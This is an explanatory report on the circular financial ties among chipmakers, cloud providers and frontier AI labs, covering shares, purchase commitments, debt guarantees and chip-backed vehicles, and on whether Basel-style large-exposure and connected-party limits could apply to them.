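# Applying concentration limits to the financial ties between cloud providers and frontier AI labs

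## The companies, their ties and the question of a limit

Concentration limits stop a bank from risking too much on a single borrower, or on companies that belong to its own owners. Nearly every banking system has them, because a bank that lends half its money to one customer will fail if that customer does. No comparable rules apply to the companies behind the boom in artificial intelligence (AI), although they have developed similar financial ties. Chipmakers and cloud companies buy shares in AI developers, lend to them and guarantee their debts. The developers spend a large part of their money on chips and computing capacity from the same companies. This raises the question of whether limits like those on banks should apply here too, and if so, to which companies and in what form.

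### From chip to cloud to lab

Training a large AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips running together in data centres, and serving it to millions of users can take even more. Most developers own far too few of these chips, so they rent computing capacity from cloud companies, which buy the chips from chipmakers.

Nvidia, by far the largest seller of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. AMD is its closest rival. Broadcom helps large customers design chips of their own, Micron makes memory chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures what most of the others design.

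The largest cloud companies are called hyperscalers. Amazon runs one of the biggest cloud businesses in the world and sells its own AI models, called Nova. Google rents out AI chips of its own design and develops the Gemini models, so it operates at every stage of the AI supply chain. Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI soon after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, according to DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026), and OpenAI became a major customer of Microsoft's cloud. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports from Microsoft's filing that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of the total.

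Neoclouds are smaller cloud companies that do little except rent out AI chips. CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale are among the best known. Nvidia has backed all three, and neoclouds often borrow against their Nvidia chips to buy more, according to Capacity's *What is circular financing in AI infrastructure* (2026). Hyperscalers are among neoclouds' biggest customers.

The companies at the far end are the frontier labs, which train the most capable models. OpenAI is still private, though its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August 2026 that it would list its shares in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought about $26.0 billion of its shares in a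 private sale alongside the public offering. The buyers include every chipmaker named above. Amazon was not among them, but it already held 14.6% of Anthropic at the listing, against Google's 13.4% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". As distribution partners, they resell Claude to their own cloud customers and keep a fee.

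### What makes an investment circular

Operating companies commonly own shares in other operating companies, and these cross-holdings are usually unremarkable. The AI cases attract attention because the two companies also trade with each other. Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for new shares in a lab, and the lab spends the $10 billion on the chipmaker's chips. In substance the chipmaker has swapped chips for shares, but its accounts will ordinarily show $10 billion of sales. This is a circular investment, meaning an investment between two firms that also trade with each other, so that money can return to the investor as sales.

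Most writers apply the term to single deals. Bloomberg Law's *Circular AI Deals Threaten to Trip Transfer Pricing Rules* (2026) defines it most briefly, as a company investing in a business that then becomes a significant customer. Capacity's definition covers credit as well as shares, and the customer commits to purchases over several years. Others use the term only for two firms that invest in each other, whether or not they trade with each other.

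The best measurements use a wider definition. They come from *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin published on 1 October 2026 by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the institution through which central banks cooperate. The bulletin gives the views of its five authors, not necessarily those of the BIS. It classes an investment relationship between two AI firms as circular if the firms were also supplier and customer at any point between 2021 and 2025.

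Three arrangements meet that test. The simplest is when the investor sells to the company it invests in, as Nvidia does when it buys shares in a lab that uses its chips. In the second, the investor is the customer, as when a cloud company puts money into a start-up whose chips it wants to buy. The start-up then receives cash from the investor twice, once for its shares and once for its product, and none of it returns to the investor as sales. In the third, the two firms sell to each other. For example, Nvidia supplies chips to the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius, invests in them and, as DW noted, also buys cloud capacity from them.

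Frost and colleagues sorted 1,246 AI firms into five layers: compute, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. They took investment deals, both equity and debt, from PitchBook, a database of private-market transactions. They took supplier and customer links from FactSet, a financial data company, and then searched by hand for links that the databases had missed. They found 972 investment relationships between AI firms.

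By value, 28.7% of AI firms' investment went to other AI firms, while 55.2% of the investment AI firms received came from other AI firms. Both percentages count the same deals, but the first is lower because AI firms also put a great deal of money into companies outside AI. Among these AI-to-AI deals, 16.1% were circular by number and 46.4% by value, so the circular deals were on average about four and a half times the size of the others. In 64% of cases the investor was also the supplier, which is the arrangement that worries people most.

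Multiplying 55.2% by 46.4% suggests that about a quarter of all the disclosed money AI firms raised came in deals where at least one investor also traded with the recipient.

Frost and colleagues had to treat a whole funding round as circular if at least one AI investor in it traded with the target, because PitchBook gives the size of a round but not how much each investor contributed. If a lab raises $10 billion, with $9.5 billion from pension funds and $0.5 billion from its chip supplier, the full $10 billion counts as circular. The value shares are therefore better read as ceilings than as estimates of the money that suppliers put into their customers. The 16.1% share of deals by number does not have this problem.

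The wide definition also includes relationships that a deal-level definition would leave out. A lab may have rented servers from a cloud company for years before that company bought a few of its shares, with no promise from the lab to buy anything in return. Frost and colleagues count that relationship as circular, and would do so even if the rental had ended before the investment. Their data on commercial links show only whether a link exists and which way it runs, so a lab that spends $1 million a year with its investor is in the same category as one that spends $10 billion.

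The test also misses some arrangements. A chipmaker can invest in a lab that rents from a neocloud that buys the chipmaker's chips. The money still flows in a circle, but if the chipmaker and the lab do not trade directly, the pair does not meet the test. Guarantees would probably not appear either, because the data cover equity and debt deals. The count stops at the end of 2025, before the very large transactions of 2026.

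The bulletin set out to describe a pattern, and its definitions are difficult to turn into a rule. A limit based on the wide definition would catch a lot of ordinary business between companies that own a few of each other's shares. A limit based on a single deal would be easy to avoid, since the parties could sign the investment and the purchase contract months apart.

### How bank regulators count

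Bank regulators avoid part of this difficulty by asking how much a bank would lose if its counterparty, the party on the other side of its deals, failed. They do not need to show that money goes round in a circle. The amount the bank would lose is its exposure, which includes loans, shares and guarantees. A guarantee is a promise to pay another firm's debt or rent if that firm does not, so it counts as exposure although no money moves when the parties sign. The difference between money spent and money at risk is large in the AI industry. Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock in the nine months to 25 October 2026, and its credit guarantees reached $118 billion, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*. An account of Nvidia's ties that covered only shares would leave out the larger amount.

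Expected sales are mostly not exposure in the banker's sense. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic has made a purchase commitment to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and must pay regardless of how much capacity it uses. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose most of that income and might be left with idle data centres, but a bank supervisor would count little beyond the unpaid bills. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed", because a slump would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its shareholdings. Of the two, a bank supervisor would count only the shareholdings as exposure. Regulators writing a rule for AI companies would have to decide whether to count lost sales as well, and that decision would change the numbers a great deal.

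The risk an exposure poses to a lender depends on how much capital the lender has. Suppose a bank has made $100 of loans, funded by $92 from depositors and $8 of capital from shareholders. Capital is a source of funding, not a store of cash. Nobody can demand it back, so losses fall on it first. If the bank has lent $10 to one company and the company repays nothing, the shareholders' $8 is gone and the depositors are short by $2. If the bank had spread that $10 evenly over a hundred borrowers, one failure would have cost it ten cents. Tier 1 capital is the regulatory term for the main loss-absorbing part of a bank's funds, chiefly shareholders' equity.

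Prudential regulation, the set of rules meant to keep financial firms able to absorb losses, includes large-exposure caps, which limit a bank's exposure to one counterparty to a share of the bank's capital. The cap would be easy to evade if a borrower could split itself into ten companies, so supervisors treat connected counterparties as one. Firms are connected if one controls the other, or if the failure of one would probably bring down the other. The second test matters for AI because a neocloud and the lab that rents most of its chips could fail together even if they have no common owner.

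A connected-party rule covers a bank's dealings with its own affiliates, owners and insiders, and it governs their terms as well as their size. An owner who controls a bank can have it lend to the owner's other businesses at a rate no independent lender would offer, and leave the depositors with the loss. Even a small loan of this kind can do harm, so regulators typically require the bank to treat connected parties roughly as it would treat strangers.

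Banks have both kinds of rule because much of the loss from a bad bet would fall on people who had no say in it, while shareholders keep the profit if the bet succeeds. Depositors cannot inspect the loans, and if they panic they can withdraw their money at once. A run on one bank can set off runs on others, and the state, which insures deposits in most countries, may have to pay.

### The question of a limit

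None of this binds an industrial company. Nvidia, Microsoft or Amazon may hold a stake of any size in a customer, provided merger law allows it, and no regulator requires them to keep a set amount of capital against it. Merger law is concerned with harm to competition and contains no test of whether the buyer could bear the loss if the investment became worthless.

The contracts do contain some ceilings. Amazon holds notes that it may convert into Anthropic shares only while its stake is at or below 12%. Amazon can waive this ceiling, but Lichtenberg reported that it chose not to for the listing. The ceiling limits the percentage of Anthropic that Amazon owns, whereas a large-exposure cap like those applied to banks would limit the value of the stake, about $161 billion at the listing price, relative to Amazon's own capital. A company could therefore own all of a small lab and stay well under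 a large-exposure cap, but exceed the cap by owning a tenth of a very large lab.

Banks that lend to AI companies are still subject to their own concentration limits, and to apply them they have to know which borrowers are connected. That is already hard to find out. Nikolas Speer, head of banking supervision at the German regulator BaFin, spoke in December 2025 of connections "which are hard to see into from the outside", according to PYMNTS's *German Regulator Warns of Risks From Muddied Ties Between AI Firms*.

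The case for a limit on the AI companies themselves can rest on separate arguments, which need not lead to the same rule. One is systemic risk, the danger that one firm's failure spreads to its investors, suppliers and lenders, and then to the wider economy. The BIS raised circular financing as a concern in its June 2026 annual report, Quartz (2026) reported. Another argument is competition. A supplier that owns part of its customer may favour that customer over others, or learn things about it that are useful to a rival. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these deals as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, has said that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators feared.

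The safety governance argument is specific to this industry. Some labs have adopted unusual legal structures to keep commercial pressure from overriding caution about dangerous AI. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board. The fear is that suppliers who are also large investors could weaken such arrangements. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so any such influence would have to come through money and access to computing capacity.

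## How the deals work and who bears the loss

Suppliers tie themselves to labs through shares, purchase contracts, guarantees and loans. These ties differ in which companies would bear the losses if a lab failed, and in how they appear in the accounts while the lab is doing well. A seller books revenue when it delivers. It also publishes its backlog, the orders that customers have signed but it has not yet filled, alongside its accounts. A rise in the value of shares that the owner still holds is an unrealised gain, which usually counts as profit although no cash has come in.

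### Shares for cash, in instalments or for cloud credit

In the earlier example, a chipmaker buys $10 billion of a lab's shares and gets the money back in chip sales. Suppose the chipmaker is Nvidia. Its gross margin was 75% in the quarter to 26 July 2026, according to its quarterly report (Nvidia, 2026), so the chips cost it about $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia books $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit, and records the shares at $10 billion. If the lab then fails and the shares become worthless, Nvidia has made $7.5 billion on the chips and lost $10 billion on the shares. It is down $2.5 billion before tax, a quarter of what an outside investor would have lost. This assumes that nobody else wanted the chips. If Nvidia could have sold them to another customer for cash, the failed investment has cost it the full $10 billion.

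Real transactions are more complicated, because labs mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, which keep part of the money. Nvidia's profits also depend on how the value of the shares changes before any failure. It records shares in private companies at cost and updates their value when it can observe a new price, such as in a later funding round. A lab that raises money at a higher valuation can therefore increase Nvidia's reported profit. Gains on shares were $23.7 billion in the six months to 26 July 2026, about a sixth of Nvidia's pre-tax profit. In the following quarter they were only $1.8 billion, after a $1 billion loss on unlisted holdings, Osmonbekov reported.

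*Is there an AI bubble?* (Francis, 2026), a map of the industry's deals, puts Nvidia's stakes in its customers at $99 billion in July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier. The $99 billion matches the total of all listed and private holdings in Nvidia's quarterly report, which gives no separate figure for customers, so the stakes in customers are probably worth less.

Investors often pay in instalments, and the headline figure is then the maximum. On 22 September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion progressively as OpenAI brought ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems into use. (The industry measures data centres by the power they draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) A letter of intent usually binds neither side, and this one did not lead to a contract for the full sum. Nvidia put $30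 billion into an OpenAI funding round in February 2026, and Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said soon afterwards that the rest was unlikely to follow. Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion in the same round, $35 billion of it subject to conditions.

Amazon has also paid Anthropic in stages. It bought $8.0 billion of convertible notes (loans that the holder can exchange for shares) between 2023 and 2025, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In April 2026 it added $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a chronology of the company's funding. Google promised $10 billion in cash and up to $30 billion more on similar terms. Instalments protect the investor, because a lab in trouble will probably miss its milestones and lose the later payments when it most needs the money.

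Amazon had therefore paid at least $13 billion for a stake worth about $161 billion at the listing price. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose the money it had paid, but it would have to write off an amount much closer to the market value. Much of that write-off would reverse gains Amazon had already reported, such as the $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025.

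A cloud company can also pay for shares with its own service. Microsoft committed $13 billion to OpenAI and had paid in $11.6 billion of it by the end of September 2025. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes this as an investment of over $13 billion, made between 2019 and 2023 for a claim on roughly 49% of OpenAI's future profits. Press reports said that much of the money came as credit on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI could spend the credit only on Azure, so that part of the investment would return to Microsoft as use of its cloud. Credit costs the investor only what it takes to run the servers, so if the lab fails with credit unspent, the investor loses nothing on the unspent part.

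Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in October 2025. Microsoft's profit claim became a shareholding of about 27%, then worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft uses the equity method, which applies when a company has significant influence over another firm, so it records its share of OpenAI's profit or loss each quarter. In the quarter to September 2025, this reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion. Amazon reports a gain when investors value Anthropic more highly, whereas Microsoft reports a loss when OpenAI spends more than it earns, even though part of that spending is revenue for Microsoft.

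### Purchase commitments

The largest sums in the industry are labs' commitments to buy. Anthropic's amended listing document of 10 November 2026 lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing and running as far as 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due within a year of 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The more widely quoted figure of $895.4 billion comes from the version filed about a week earlier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of that earlier total depends on conditions or carries termination rights, which leaves about $682 billion with neither.

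Three hyperscalers account for less than a third of the total. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, the same terms as its $110 billion commitment to Amazon. The Microsoft commitment was $30 billion when the companies announced it in November 2025, along with Microsoft's promise to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Smaller suppliers have long contracts too. TeraWulf, a data-centre company, has leased Anthropic about 401 megawatts in Kentucky for twenty years. CoreWeave has announced a deal reported at $6.8 billion, but capefearadvisors could not find it in any of CoreWeave's securities filings.

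These contracts put very little on either side's balance sheet at the start. The cloud company adds the amount to its backlog and books revenue as it supplies the capacity. The lab discloses the obligation in the notes to its accounts and records a cost when the capacity arrives, although a lease becomes a liability on its balance sheet once it begins. Sean points out that the lab pays only as the cloud company hands over capacity, so a late data centre also delays payment.

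A lab's duty to pay for unused capacity protects its cloud provider only to the extent that the lab can pay. If Anthropic became insolvent, Amazon and Google would join its other creditors in claiming damages, and they would normally have to subtract whatever they earned from renting the capacity to someone else. The backlog of Anthropic's orders would disappear without a write-down, because companies don't count undelivered orders as assets. The losses would come from the chips and buildings bought to fill those orders. The size of the losses would depend on whether other customers still wanted computing power, and the failure of a frontier lab would be a bad sign for demand.

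Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, Francis notes. That is about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the commitments due over the next twelve months, and the company must also pay its staff. Its annual rate of sales rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion by April, so revenue will probably soon cover more of the commitments. But PitchBook (2026) calculated that the company had deployed $126.8 billion of capital without yet generating any cumulative free cash flow, the cash left over after running costs and investment, so for now its suppliers are also relying on its investors.

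Oracle's relationship with OpenAI rests mainly on a contract of this kind. In September 2025 OpenAI said its agreement with Oracle, for up to 4.5 gigawatts, was worth over $300 billion over five years. Oracle's backlog had risen by $317 billion in the three months to August, to $455 billion, and its shares rose by about a third in a day. To supply the capacity, Oracle has to rent or build data centres and fill them with chips. At the end of November 2025 it disclosed $248 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centres and cloud capacity, with terms of fifteen to nineteen years. Oracle would owe that rent even if OpenAI left after five years or stopped paying after two, and it would need new tenants for sites it had taken on largely to serve one customer. The landlords, and the banks that lent to them, would bear a loss only if Oracle also failed to pay.

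### Warrants and shares of revenue

In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to a deal under which it planned to install six gigawatts of AMD chips, and AMD gave it a warrant, or right, to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, at a fixed price of one cent each. OpenAI earns this right in steps as it buys more chips, and AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the last of them $600. At that price the whole warrant would be worth $96 billion, and OpenAI could sell the shares to pay for chips.

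AMD spends no cash on the warrant. Its other shareholders bear the cost, because they end up owning a smaller part of the company. US accounting rules generally treat shares given to a customer as a discount, so AMD must deduct their value from the revenue it books on the chips. A supplier that buys shares in its customer books the full revenue, which looks better. If OpenAI failed, it would not earn the rest of the warrant, and AMD would lose future orders and any money OpenAI still owed it. OpenAI is also exposed to AMD, because a fall in AMD's share price would cut the money OpenAI could raise for its purchases.

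Nvidia has received warrants rather than given them. In the quarter to July 2026 it obtained rights to buy $4.8 billion of shares in listed companies, and it valued those rights at $824 million.

Some suppliers take a share of the customer's revenue. OpenAI pays Microsoft a percentage of its sales, reportedly 20%. In April 2026 the two companies agreed to end the payments in 2030 and cap their total. Microsoft books the money as it earns it, so if OpenAI failed, Microsoft would lose future income and perhaps the latest payment.

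Nvidia's revenue-sharing deals with neoclouds put more at risk. The neocloud buys Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia promises to rent computing capacity from it. The neocloud can withdraw that capacity at any time and sell it to someone else at a better price. Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers use the capacity, and if the deal meets certain criteria, Nvidia also receives part of what they pay. In effect, Nvidia is promising the neocloud a minimum level of demand. When demand is strong, Nvidia sells the chips, shares the rental income and rents little itself. If a lab that had been renting the capacity failed and nobody replaced it, Nvidia would have to pay for computing it might not need. These commitments stood at $36 billion in July 2026 and $32 billion in October.

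### Guarantees of debt and rent

In July 2026 Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* relayed reports that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for an OpenAI data centre in southern Ohio, and a separate plan to finance $350 billion of chip purchases. The deal Nvidia signed in August was much smaller, guaranteeing up to $105 billion in connection with OpenAI's leases on the first 4.25 gigawatts of the site. SB Energy, an arm of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will own and run the campus, and OpenAI has signed for twenty years. Nvidia gets a site that will use its chips almost exclusively, and an option to guarantee about 3.8 gigawatts more. It also invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy, according to Lilly (2026), *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*.

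If OpenAI defaults, SB Energy must first try to let the site to someone else at the same price and, if that fails, try to sell it. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, reports that Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall, up to its cap. Suppose OpenAI's default left $10 billion owing on one part of the site, all of it guaranteed. If a buyer paid $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $3 billion. If the best offer in a general slump was $2 billion, Nvidia would owe $8 billion when its chip sales were probably falling too. OpenAI has agreed to repay whatever Nvidia pays out, but a claim on an insolvent company may be worth very little.

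Dina calls this a guarantee of the buildings' value, not of OpenAI's rent. Nvidia's quarterly report, filed nine days later, is a more reliable source and describes the guarantees as limited to "defined portions of lease and power payments". Either way, Nvidia has not promised to cover the full cost of the site or everything OpenAI owes. SB Energy and its lenders would bear any losses beyond the guarantee.

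The $105 billion is also a maximum, and Nvidia's exposure has not yet reached it. Each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease on that part of the site begins. Nvidia expects the first of nine building phases to finish in its fiscal year 2029, which starts at the end of January 2028, and Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) gives 2028 for the first 800 megawatts. So if OpenAI had failed in December 2026, Nvidia would have lost little or nothing on the Ohio guarantee, though it would have lost heavily on its OpenAI shares. The amount at risk rises as each phase opens and falls over the life of each lease. Nvidia's obligation ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.

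Nvidia also guarantees rent for neoclouds. In July, the most it could owe under these guarantees was $3.5 billion, partly covered by $712 million that the neoclouds had set aside in escrow. By October, Nvidia's guarantees other than Ohio had grown to about $13 billion, according to totals that Colette Kress, its finance chief and interim chief executive, gave analysts. Nvidia records the neocloud guarantees at fair value, which is roughly what it would cost to pass the risk to someone else. In July that value was too small to report separately, and the maximum appears only in the notes to the accounts. Nvidia has also signed about $20 billion of leases, lasting about 15 years, on data centres that it expects to hand over to other companies. If nobody takes them on, Nvidia will owe the rent itself.

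### Chip-backed loans and special-purpose vehicles

Neoclouds that borrow against their chips usually do so through a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold one set of assets and the debt that paid for them. The vehicle borrows, often from private credit funds (investment funds that lend in place of banks), buys the chips and rents them out under a long contract. The chips and the rental income are the lenders' security. The chipmaker books the sale on delivery and has its cash, so it is exposed to a default only if it has given a guarantee or holds shares in the borrower.

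If the lab at the end of the chain stops paying, the lenders can take the chips and rent them to another customer or sell them. But AI chips lose value quickly as better ones come out, and a wave of repossessed chips would push prices down further. Lenders therefore rely heavily on the rental contract and on whoever guarantees it. The security may also be weaker than it looks. *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the BIS warned in its June 2026 annual report that borrowers may be pledging the same asset more than once.

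One of the largest of these vehicles buys Google's chips, known as TPUs, and leases them to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described the plan while the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were still finding lenders. The vehicle would issue $31 billion of senior notes in two classes and $4.5 billion of junior notes, and Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, would support the value of the senior notes. The financing has since gone through. According to capefearadvisors, the vehicle carries about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it.

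If the lab stops paying and the chips bring in too little to repay the debt, the junior lenders in a structure like this normally lose first. Broadcom would then have to pay on its guarantee, and the senior lenders would lose only what the guarantee did not cover. Anthropic uses the chips without borrowing the money itself, reportedly to keep the debt off its balance sheet. Anyone who looked only at its loans would miss most of this arrangement, although the lease payments should appear among its commitments.

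BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing" because they work like debt but mostly stay off the companies' balance sheets. Hyperscalers use them too, and banks extend funding lines to the vehicles. Eren (2026), in *Building AI on credit*, finds that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet deals are funding a growing share of AI construction. A financier can also hold several kinds of claim on one lab. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), BNP Paribas supported an $830 million debt financing for a data centre of the French developer Mistral, invested in Mistral's shares and uses its models.

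### Why suppliers finance their customers

Selling on credit is much older than AI. Nvidia usually expects payment soon after delivery, but it has given some financially strong customers between 90 days and a year to pay for large data centres. On 26 July 2026 its customers owed it $63.1 billion, up from $38.5 billion six months earlier, and five of them owed 70% of the total. Frost and colleagues use economic research on this kind of credit to explain why AI firms invest in companies they trade with.

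Part of their answer is that a supplier can see how intensively a customer uses its product and how quickly the customer's business is growing, while an outside lender cannot. A cloud company, for instance, knows each day how much computing a lab is using. It can also cut the lab off if payments stop, a quicker remedy than most lenders have.

Frost and colleagues also point to the need to secure scarce inputs. Chips, electricity and finished data centres are all in short supply. Once a company has spent the money to build a site for one lab, the lab could demand a lower price. A long purchase commitment guards against this, and in return the lab can be fairly sure that the capacity will not go to a competitor. Customers also finance their suppliers to secure inputs. Kress told analysts in November that some of Nvidia's suppliers might need capital to expand, and that providing it was a very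 good use of Nvidia's money.

A strong backer also makes borrowing cheaper. Axios cited reports that the Ohio developer could borrow on better terms with Nvidia behind OpenAI than with OpenAI alone. Nvidia borrowed $25 billion in June 2026 and paid about 5% on the ten-year portion. Oracle recently paid up to 8.65% to borrow $10 billion, Francis notes. The two companies borrowed at different times and probably on different terms, so only part of the gap reflects the strength of the borrower. Still, each percentage point of interest on $100 billion of debt costs $1 billion a year.

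Most of that saving comes from moving risk onto Nvidia's shareholders and lenders. When the July talks became public, Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% in a morning, and the cost of insuring its bonds against default had its biggest intraday rise since active trading in that insurance began the previous November. A guarantee lowers the total cost of a project only if Nvidia can judge or bear the risk better than the project's lenders could. It may well be able to, given its cash and its knowledge of demand for its chips.

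A supplier's judgement of its customers is less reliable because the supplier wants the sale. Francis recalls that the telecoms equipment makers Lucent, Nortel and Motorola lent customers the money to buy their equipment, booked the sales as revenue and later wrote the loans off. These companies presumably knew their customers well too, but that did not prevent the losses.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era (2026)* argues that a cloud company invests in a lab "at a valuation it declares", gets most of the money back as cloud revenue, and then sees its shares rise when the lab uses the computing to justify a higher price. The claim about price is weak for Anthropic, because outside investors led its funding rounds of September 2025 and February 2026, and the stock market has set the price since November. The claim about revenue is stronger, although the minimum payments to Amazon and Google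 make up only about a quarter of Anthropic's commitments.

Huang defended Nvidia in September by saying that it puts in a little money and gets a lot back. The figures partly support him. Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on shares in the nine months to October 2026 and had revenue of about $294 billion. Even if the companies it invested in had spent all of that money on Nvidia's chips, it would account for only a fifth of Nvidia's sales. This comparison leaves out chips that customers bought with loans they got with the help of Nvidia's guarantees or rental commitments, and Nvidia does not publish a figure for those.

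## How large-exposure caps work for banks

Banks lend to many of the data-centre owners, neoclouds and special-purpose vehicles in these deals, and the law limits how much each bank may have at stake with one borrower. Most countries base their rules on *Large exposures*, a standard from the Basel Committee, which is a group of central banks and bank supervisors. The standard has no legal force until a country adopts it, and a country may set stricter limits.

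The cap fills a gap in the ordinary capital rules. Those rules require more capital for a risky loan than for a safe one, and a bank adds up the requirements loan by loan, as if it had spread its money over an unlimited number of tiny loans. One very large loan therefore needs about as much capital as a hundred similar small loans with the same total.

### The ratio and its ceilings

A bank adds up its exposures to a counterparty, or to a group of connected counterparties, and divides the total by its Tier 1 capital. The result must never exceed 25%, so a bank with $40 billion of Tier 1 capital may have up to $10 billion of exposure to one group. If it exceeds the limit, it must tell its supervisor immediately and quickly bring the ratio back within the limit.

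A bank must report any exposure of 10% of its Tier 1 capital or more, which is officially a "large exposure" even though it is well below the ceiling. The bank must also report any exposure that would reach 10% if guarantees and collateral were not subtracted, which lets the supervisor see how heavily the bank depends on them. It must report its twenty largest exposures whatever their size.

A lower ceiling of 15% applies to exposures between global systemically important banks, the thirty or so banks whose failure would do the most damage to the world's financial system. The Basel Committee worries that when one of them fails, investors start to doubt the others because they may hold similar assets or may have lent to the failed bank.

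As a rough illustration of how a 15% cap differs from a 25% cap, suppose a bank's Tier 1 capital is 12% of its risk-weighted assets (its loans and other assets, scaled by how risky they are). The Basel minimum is 6%, so the bank can lose about half its capital before falling below it. If the bank has 25% of its capital at stake with each of several other banks, two failures with nothing repaid would use up that margin. With 15% at stake with each, it would take four failures.

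Lending to governments and central banks is exempt from the cap, and so is the part of any loan that a government guarantees, if the guarantee meets the conditions. A qualifying state guarantee for data-centre loans would therefore exempt the part it covered.

### What a bank has to count

A bank generally counts its loans, bonds and shares at their accounting value. Under the Basel standard, if it has agreed to lend a company more money on request, it multiplies the undrawn amount by a conversion factor that depends on the type of commitment but is at least 10%. At a factor of 40%, an undrawn credit line of $5 billion adds $2 billion to the exposure.

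When a bank receives a guarantee on a loan, the guaranteed part of its exposure moves from the borrower to the guarantor. Say a bank has lent $10 billion to a neocloud and a chipmaker guarantees $6 billion of the loan. The bank now counts $4 billion against the neocloud and $6 billion against the chipmaker. A bank that collected guarantees from the same chipmaker on loans to a dozen neoclouds would build up a very large exposure to the chipmaker.

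A guarantee reduces a bank's exposure under the cap only if it covers the bank's own claim. Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio covers parts of what OpenAI owes to the owner of the site. A bank that had lent to the owner probably could not count it, though the guarantee would surely reassure the bank.

Cash and tradable securities held as collateral reduce a bank's exposure, but buildings, unpaid invoices and equipment do not. A $10 billion loan secured on a data centre and everything inside it therefore counts as a $10 billion exposure. That looks harsh for an ordinary office block, but it is easier to defend for AI chips because they lose value quickly.

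Banks also invest through funds and special-purpose vehicles. The bank must generally look through the structure to the companies underneath and count its share of each. If it owns a tenth of a fund that holds $1 billion of one company's debt, it has a $100 million exposure to that company. For any company where its share is less than 0.25% of the bank's Tier 1 capital, it may count the fund itself as the borrower instead. If a bank cannot find out what a larger structure holds, it must assign the amount to an "unknown client", a single fictional borrower that combines all such amounts and is subject to the same 25% cap.

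### When two borrowers count as one

Control is the easier of the two tests for grouping borrowers, because owning more than half the votes automatically counts as control. Below that level, a bank has to look at other signs, such as the power to appoint most of the board or a contractual veto over key decisions.

The other test, economic interdependence, is whether financial trouble at one company would probably cause the other difficulty in raising money or repaying its debts. The Basel Committee lists seven criteria that a bank must consider at a minimum. The clearest is whether dealings with one company account for half or more of the other's yearly receipts or spending. The Committee's example is a property owner and a tenant who pays a significant part of the rent. A company that owns one data centre and lets it to one lab fits that example almost exactly.

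The list also includes a company that sells much of its output to a customer it could not easily replace, two borrowers that expect to repay from the same source, and two companies that depend on the same funder and could not find another. A guarantee can also link companies, but only if it is so large that the guarantor would probably default if it had to pay. Nvidia has enough revenue to pay out a good deal before that test would link it to the companies it supports.

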